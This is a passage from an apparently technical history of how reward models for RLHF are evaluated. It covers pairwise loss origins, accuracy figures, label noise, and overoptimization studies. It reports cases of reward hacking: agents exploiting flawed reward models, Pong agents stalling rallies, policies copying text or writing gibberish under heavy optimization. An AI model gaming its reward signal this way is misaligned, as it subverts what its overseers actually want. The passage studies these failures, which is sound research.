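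Burges and colleagues chose the factor partly by trial and error, testing ten rules and keeping the one that did best on validation data from web search. With it, LambdaRank clearly beat RankNet on artificial data and also did better on web search, where a linear version matched a two-layer RankNet over the longer result lists. On a small dataset of 400 queries from an intranet, the difference was not statistically significant. They also describe RankNet as still very effective at optimizing NDCG, provided that one uses NDCG to choose which trained network to keep. Researchers who trained on pairs could therefore avoid some of the harm from the mismatch between pairwise error and NDCG by selecting networks on the measure they cared about.

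*Learning to Rank* (2007) argues that the pairwise approach ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a list. It introduces a method that trains on whole lists instead, and reports better search results with it. The pairwise method with modified gradients still did well in 2010, when a group of models using LambdaMART, a version of LambdaRank built from decision trees, won one of the two tracks of Yahoo's ranking competition. XGBoost, a widely used machine learning library, still uses an NDCG objective based on LambdaMART as its default for ranking.

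NDCG would not suit most reward models without changes. Like pairwise accuracy, it ignores the size of the score gaps, and it gives little weight to the low-scoring answers that a policy gradient is supposed to make less probable. The way these researchers chose their measure is a more useful precedent. They considered how people use a ranked list and weighted the errors accordingly.

### Where reward modeling got its loss

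The people who developed RLHF used the same loss as RankNet more than a decade later, but their citations suggest they did not borrow it from search. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. They wrote that their loss follows the Bradley-Terry model and is a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and they compared the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess. Their reference list includes Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard and Elo, but not RankNet, RankBoost or Joachims's paper.

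Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the approach to language models. They asked labelers to pick the best of four texts and fitted the reward model by raising

log [ e^r(chosen) / sum of e^r over all four texts ]

This is Luce's rule for a choice among four options, and with two options it reduces to log σ(d). Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the practice of asking people to choose, but give no source for the formula.

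On this evidence, RLHF took its loss from statistical models of choice. Ranking research may still have influenced it without being cited, perhaps through the earlier work on reinforcement learning from preferences that Christiano and colleagues cite. But the formula is easy to reach independently, as Zermelo's case had already shown. The RankNet researchers reached it through neural networks while rejecting Bradley and Terry's version.

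## Preference learning enters reinforcement learning, 2011 to 2020

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses them, to collect more reward. If the reward comes from a learned model, each adjustment changes what that model has to score next, whereas ranking web pages doesn't change the pages. The researchers who developed this kind of training in the 2010s judged it mainly by how well the finished policy did, such as its score in a game or how often people preferred its writing. They used held-out comparisons to tune reward models and look for faults, and most didn't report pairwise accuracy.

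### From whole runs to video clips

Programmers usually write an agent's reward by hand, for example one point for each enemy ship destroyed. But they can't easily write a formula for a task like cleaning a table, even though people can judge the result. From 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues instead asked people to compare complete runs of an agent and learned from the answers. Christiano and colleagues note that this work dealt with small problems, for which researchers could define the relevant features themselves. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed showing an expert two short runs that began in the same situation. Their program chose which runs to show, to find the policy the expert had in mind with as few questions as possible.

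In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep networks to learn much more complex behavior, without hand-made features. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers dropped the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's total is the sum of those scores. If the two totals are R₁ and R₂, the Bradley-Terry model gives

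P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

and training minimizes the usual loss, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip.

People sometimes click on the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious, but the basic formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. The probability that a labeler prefers clip 1 becomes 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. If a labeler picks a clip that the reward model scores 10 points lower than the other, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

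They also trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the normalized scores. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent labelers the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Selecting pairs this way made results worse on some tasks, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later found it no better than choosing clips at random.

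For each reward model, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons to prevent overfitting. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, but reported no accuracy figure. They mainly judged agents by the true reward, which the tasks supplied but the researchers hid from the agents. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. New behaviors, such as a robot doing backflips, had no true reward, so the researchers judged the agent by eye and published videos. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

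### Fresh comparisons during training

Labelers kept comparing new clips as the agent improved, and the reward model kept learning from them, which researchers call online collection. To see whether this mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using only comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. Testing it on held-out clips from the start of training would probably not have revealed this, because an untrained agent can't keep up such rallies.

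The drawback is that labelers have to be available throughout the training run. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticizes the method for needing thousands of labels and constant human supervision.

### Fit and performance in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations by a human player and trained agents on nine Atari games. In most runs, a simulated labeler preferred whichever clip had earned more points. When an agent played badly, the researchers wanted to know whether the reward model had failed to fit the comparisons or the agent had failed to maximize the reward. They measured fit by comparing the reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible. The loss on a tie is at least log 2, or 0.69, so if 40% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.28.

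The reward model fit worst in Enduro, a racing game, where its loss was more than four times the minimum. Yet Enduro was the only game in which the agents beat the human player in every version of the experiment. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so the simulated labeler preferred one clip to another even when the two were almost identical. The reward model couldn't rank many of these pairs, but it learned to recognize crashes, which affect the score much more.

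In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed close to the minimum. But when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents exploited flaws in the models, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. When labels were collected during training, labelers could mark down this behavior as soon as it appeared.

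These results suggest that fitting the comparisons well is neither necessary nor sufficient for training a good agent, but the evidence has two limitations. The losses are for training comparisons, not held-out ones. Many clips from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye also contain no points, so unavoidable ties account for much of the loss, and a reward model can more easily get close to the minimum.

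Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true reward and found that the two usually matched better over 1,000 steps of play than over 25. These plots can reveal errors in the size of the learned reward that comparisons miss, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same result against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. The paper's conclusion, however, is based on game scores. The method beat pure imitation of the human player in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in two.

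### Learned rewards for summaries

Summarization has no built-in score, so researchers often used ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. But ROUGE is poor at telling good summaries of an article from mediocre ones. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, five for each of 500 articles. They tried two methods: predicting each rating directly, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss on the ten pairs formed from each article's five summaries.

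The rank correlation between the learned reward and the human ratings was 0.505 for the pairwise version and 0.487 for direct prediction, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1, a common version of ROUGE. Of the summaries that each measure put in the "good" group, the share that were actually good was 56% for the pairwise version, 54% for direct prediction and 39% for ROUGE-1. A summary counted as actually good if people rated it at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and placed it in the top two for its article.

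Böhm and colleagues argued that a good reward need not be a good evaluation metric. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality, while a reward mainly has to separate the best from the rest. Search researchers had used similar reasoning to give more weight to the top of a list.

To test their reward, they used it in place of ROUGE in an existing summarization system. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 with ROUGE to 2.20 with the new reward, although the ROUGE scores fell. The trial was small, but the reward that matched human judgments more closely also produced the better policy, even though 44% of the summaries it classified as good were not.

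### When labelers reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Neither their main text nor their appendix on labeling gives an accuracy figure for the reward model. They evaluated policies by having people choose between their outputs. With 5,000 labels, they trained one policy to continue stories in a positive tone and another to write vivid descriptions. Labelers preferred the first to the original model 88% of the time and the second 86% of the time.

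For summarization, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used up to 60,000 labels and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. Labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the same number of labels for summaries from the original model alone, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. Collecting labels during training made no clear difference for the two style tasks. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the gap may be noise. On Reddit posts, labelers also preferred a policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

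Labelers also chose the 60,000-label policy's summaries over the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. The policy mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries straight from the source. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did even better with labelers. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence can be checked very quickly. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with researchers only 38% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and chance agreement was 25%.

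Human judgment of the policy was therefore also fallible, because the same labelers had provided the preferences used to train the reward model. High accuracy in predicting their choices would have shown only that the reward model had learned their preference for copying.

Testing the reward model alone can also miss faults that arise later in the pipeline. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write fluent text of that kind. The bug would not have changed the reward model's accuracy.

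### Accuracy in the 2020 summarization project

Ziegler and colleagues attributed some of their problems to online data collection, which let bad labels enter training before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained new policies, and sent some of those policies' summaries to labelers in the next batch. By the end, about 8,700 of the comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning. They also trained the labelers closely, and researchers and labelers agreed 77% of the time on one set of comparisons.

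Of the five papers from 2017 to 2020, only "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports reward model accuracy in detail. For each reward model, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random seeds, then kept the version that did best on validation comparisons the labelers were confident about. Removing low-confidence labels or data from less reliable labelers didn't improve accuracy, so they kept both.

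"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) presented the effect of scale on accuracy as a finding in its own right. Across seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model takes about three times as much data. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human labeler.

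The paper also measures how often labelers agree with one another, with two reward models and with ROUGE. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same policy:

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
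| 6.7B after RLHF, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 55.2% |

The larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with one another, even on news articles, which it had never trained on. Its accuracy fell by seven points on summaries from the policy after RLHF. But agreement between labelers also fell, by about ten points with a standard error of six, so the model's accuracy may have fallen only because these summaries were harder to tell apart.

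Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs with known differences. The larger model scored the original summary higher than a version with the people's roles reversed about 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edit higher about 10 to 14 percentage points less often than human judges preferred it. Tests like these can reveal specific faults that overall accuracy does not show.

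The paper's main result still came from human judgments of the policy's summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 65% after the researchers corrected for length.

### Pushing the policy too hard

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a natural way to evaluate a metric is to optimize it and see whether people like the results. They did this with best-of-N, choosing from up to 2,048 summaries per post. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by any of three reward models, and peaked at a much lower quality. The reward models also agreed with labelers more often than ROUGE did, by around ten points, so the result supports accuracy as a rough guide. But that gap is large, and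 the result doesn't show that a difference of one or two points between reward models would matter.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) describes a series of policies trained with PPO on an earlier reward model, with a weaker KL penalty for some so that they could move further from the starting model. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With heavier training, quality fell even though the reward model predicted that it would rise. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) later measured this pattern in detail.

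The final policies in the paper had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting models, while one overoptimized policy reached about 250. Its summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics included the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Its other summaries repeated much of the same wording, regardless of the post's topic. All the policies in this series trained on the same reward model, so its validation accuracy could not distinguish the policies people liked from those that wrote gibberish.

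## Validation accuracy and overoptimization at the laboratories, 2021 to 2023

After the summarization project, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used RLHF to build general chat assistants. Their papers reported their reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons, and Anthropic and Meta argued that better reward models would produce better assistants. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also studied how reward models fail when a policy is heavily optimized against them. Their results gave reasons to be careful with any measurement of a reward model taken before that optimization.

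### A prediction about training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of teaching a language model good behavior: training it to imitate good examples, and fitting a reward model to pairs of good and bad examples with the usual −log σ(d) loss. They tried both at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and reported nearly all their results as some form of accuracy. They made their own split of OpenAI's summary comparisons, with 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. Because an imitation model doesn't output a score, they counted a pair as correct if the model gave the better summary a higher average log probability per token.

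Reward models were much more accurate than imitation models on tasks with many levels of quality, such as summarization, and they also improved more with size. On yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a program passes its tests, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

Askell and colleagues trained no policies with reinforcement learning in the paper, but they expected the results of such training to improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities". They reasoned that a model that struggles to recognize good behavior will also struggle to produce it, and that this logic "should become irrefutable" once the reward model supplies the reward. This is a good argument that a reward model needs some minimum accuracy, but a weaker argument that each further point of accuracy helps, because the policy will go on to write answers unlike those in the test. The results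 of one of their experiments hinted at this problem. When reward models picked the best of up to 100 programs, the chance of picking a correct program didn't rise steadily with the number of candidates for some models.

### Accuracy in the first chat assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one training batch solved this and greatly improved validation accuracy.

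The InstructGPT researchers used accuracy to test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others, so most of what the reward model had learned carried over to new labelers. The researchers judged the policies mainly by human preference, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

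An appendix to the InstructGPT paper gives an early sign that a reward model's validation results might matter little for the policy trained on it. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss than those with 6 billion, but in preliminary experiments the smaller models led to equally strong PPO policies. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout because the larger ones were expensive and unstable to train. The appendix reports no numbers for this comparison, and the instability may have hidden a real advantage of the larger models.

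At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, a simple formula roughly described held-out accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model about 0.5. The gain from data is close to what OpenAI had found for summaries, but the gain from size is much smaller. No simple formula fitted when Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summaries, where accuracy behaved differently for small and large models.

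Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, which they considered important because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. For each size of score gap d, they compared the reward model's accuracy with σ(d), the accuracy it should have if its probabilities are right. Models trained only on helpfulness matched σ(d) very well, and those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident.

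Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on test pairs from Anthropic's initial models, 70% on pairs from models that used best-of-N, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with RLHF. Its accuracy fell because the later answers were better and harder to tell apart. Yet the later data was more useful. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another with the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

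### Label noise and the ceiling on accuracy

Labelers make mistakes, so even a perfect reward model wouldn't match every label. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, that the label is right with probability q, and that the reward model is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

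If 75% of the test labels are correct (q = 0.75), a perfect reward model scores 75%, one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%. Noise of this kind keeps reward models in the right order on average, but it multiplies the difference between their scores by 2q − 1, here one half. Researchers then need about four times as many test pairs to detect the difference.

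The laboratories didn't know q, but they did publish how often people agreed:

| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, on summaries | 73% |
| InstructGPT paper | Labelers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT paper | Labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |

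The highest accuracy a reward model can reach may be above the rate at which labelers agree, though people sometimes treat that rate as the ceiling. Two labelers who are each right 75% of the time, independently, agree on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard and labelers agree on 72.6% of them, each labeler is right about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score about 84%. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and labelers choose at random on the rest, the same agreement rate means that 45.2% of pairs are obvious. The best possible score is then 45.2% plus half of the remaining 54.8%, or 72.6%. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, could therefore have been almost perfect or more than ten points short.

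Labelers' errors are also correlated. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. If a reward model learns this preference, its measured accuracy can rise because it matches the labelers' mistakes, even as its true accuracy falls.

Later researchers nevertheless used human agreement as a benchmark. *InfAlign* (2024) used reward models with accuracies between 76.4% and 77.7% as a stand-in for human preferences, noting that human agreement on the same tasks was often below 77%. That is a reasonable defense of using the models, but it doesn't show that they couldn't be improved.

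### Strong and weak preferences in Llama 2

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for the chatbot that it described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of data for testing. Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the preference:

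| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy depends partly on how many close pairs the test contains. The share of close pairs rose sharply over Meta's 14 weekly batches because the chatbot improved and annotators found it harder to choose between responses. A reward model of constant quality would therefore have scored lower on later batches.

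*Llama 2* also contains perhaps the clearest statement of why the laboratories cared about accuracy. It calls reward model accuracy "one of the most important proxies for the final performance" of the chatbot and argues that, all else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chatbot. Successive versions of the chatbot improved along with the reward models, but they also had more prompts and fresher data. Meta didn't report a test that varied only the reward model's accuracy.

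Meta's researchers thought accuracy on pairs of clearly different answers mattered most for the chatbot. This is plausible early in training, when the chatbot still writes many bad answers. Later, most of its answers to a prompt may be close in quality, and on such pairs the helpfulness model's accuracy was less than five percentage points above chance.

In one experiment, Meta changed the distribution of a reward model's scores with little effect on its accuracy. The researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap d, giving a loss of −log σ(d − m), with a larger margin for stronger preferences. The reward model then had to separate clearly different answers by more. Overall accuracy on helpfulness pairs went from 62.5% to 63.0% with a small margin and 62.9% with a large one. But the scores moved toward two extremes, especially with the large margin, and Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive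 to such changes.

### What outsiders could test

Outside researchers could check little of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their reward models private, and Meta released its chatbot but not its reward models or comparisons. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data, promised to release the harmlessness data, and complained that sharing such data was not standard practice. They argued that preference data, unlike a language model, couldn't be used for harm.

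By 2023, the public sets that Meta used included 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, 176,625 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI, and 13,333 comparisons from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model. There were also 74,882 from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection based on Reddit votes, and over a million from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For public reward models, Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, from the researchers who had compiled the Stanford data, and one from the volunteer project Open Assistant:

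| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | OpenAI summaries | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% | 54.7% | 75.7% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 80.0% |

SteamSHP-XL beat Open Assistant's model by 21 points on the Stanford data but lost to it by 34 points on harmlessness, where SteamSHP-XL did much worse than chance. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, reward models trained mainly for helpfulness had also done much worse than chance on harmlessness, because the most harmless reply is often a refusal. Meta's model had an advantage on the public test sets because its training data included public sets. Accuracy on these test sets partly measures how closely a reward model's training data resembles the test data. RewardBench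 later reused several of the test sets.

### Reward models under optimization

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half to study what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores. They trained a policy on one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores than the other. The two reward models presumably had similar accuracy, yet their scores differed on the answers the policy had learned to write. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger.

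Both halves may have had the same flaws, so Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different stages of training. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead of replies to held-out prompts. Counting only which answer the reward model scored higher, and not by how much, made little difference.

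Measuring such failures precisely would take many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human labellers. Their gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. The labels had no random errors, so label noise couldn't explain a proxy's mistakes.

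They expressed the amount of optimization as KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Each answer the policy could write has a rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of N random answers has density N × u^(N−1) at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is 0.19 for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16, 5.91 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

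The derivation assumes that the policy rarely generates the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is, while the formula's value grows without limit. The discrepancy matters most for short answers with few possible wordings.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence (not the score gap, as elsewhere). Two formulas then described how the gold reward changed:

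best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines how much the policy gains early on and β how quickly the gains run out. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

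A made-up example shows what β does. Suppose two proxies both have α = 1, but β is 0.25 for the first and 0.20 for the second. With best-of-N, the gold reward would be:

| Amount of selection | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (N of about 2) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| d = 2 (N of about 150) | 1.00, its peak | 1.20 |
| d = 2.5 (N of about 1,400) | 0.94 | 1.25, its peak |
| d = 3 (N of about 22,000) | 0.75 | 1.20 |

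The proxies are almost equally good under light selection, but the second is 60% better at d = 3.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts don't always follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. By N = 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect errors like the last one, where the gold reward itself departs from what people want.

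Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward then rises by 0.75 for each extra point of proxy reward, however high the proxy goes. The proxy's pairwise accuracy would be 83%, and more noise would lower both numbers. If this were the only kind of error, accuracy would be a very good guide to how well a reward model works in training. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to optimization moving the policy's answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

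### What changed the curves

Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size had a validation loss close to the 0.693 of random guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

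Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, and its effect was similar to early stopping. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

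Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

All the main experiments used InstructGPT's prompts and models, and the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model. Some evidence suggests that the curve applies more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted policies trained with DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

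### Measuring before optimization

Validation accuracy and validation loss are both measured on answers from the starting policy, at the left end of these curves. As with OpenAI's overoptimized summarization policies, neither can be used to decide when to stop training. They also do not directly measure the coefficient β, which accounted for all the difference between small and large proxy reward models under reinforcement learning.

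Validation results may predict how robust a reward model is to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and found what they called weak evidence for this. The result favors evaluating reward models before using them to train a policy. However, it concerns loss rather than accuracy, and all the reward models were trained on labels from the same gold model for answers from the same policy. Developers comparing public reward models are usually choosing among models trained on different data, for use with a policy whose answers were in none of that data.

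## Measures of distance between reward functions, 2020 to 2024

While the laboratories reported accuracy, other reinforcement learning researchers looked for a way to measure the distance between a learned reward function and the true one without training a policy. They wanted to prove that a small distance guarantees low regret, which is the true reward lost when a policy optimizes the learned reward instead of the true one. They found such measures for simulated robots and small artificial environments, but none became standard for language models. Their theory also helps to explain how optimizing a reward model with almost perfect accuracy can ruin a policy.

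### Different rewards, same policies

Subtracting one reward function's values from another's doesn't reliably show whether the two favor the same policies. Doubling every reward can put the new function far from the original, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Two functions with tiny values can be close and still favor opposite policies.

Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it is slow and can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, so the learned reward looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, which the user likes least.

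In tasks with many steps, there is a subtler kind of harmless change. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over a long run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the policy can't affect. Programmers use potential shaping to give an agent hints, such as a small reward for each step toward a goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that it never changes which policies are best.

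Scaling a reward model's outputs or shifting them by a constant doesn't change its pairwise accuracy, but potential shaping can reverse which of two short clips gets the higher reward. A reward model could therefore lose accuracy without becoming a worse training target.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure is called EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. The first step, canonicalization, removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

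C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × average R(s′, A, S′) − average R(s, A, S′) − γ × average R(S, A, S′)

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. A state's potential affects the average reward for leaving it, so adding and subtracting these averages cancels the shaping. The second step calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

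D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one example, an agent can stay where it is or move between a hall and a goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The true reward is 1 whenever the agent ends a step at the goal. The shaped reward adds potential-based shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 4 at the goal. Under the flawed reward, the agent earns reward only by entering the goal, so the best policy is to keep leaving and coming back.

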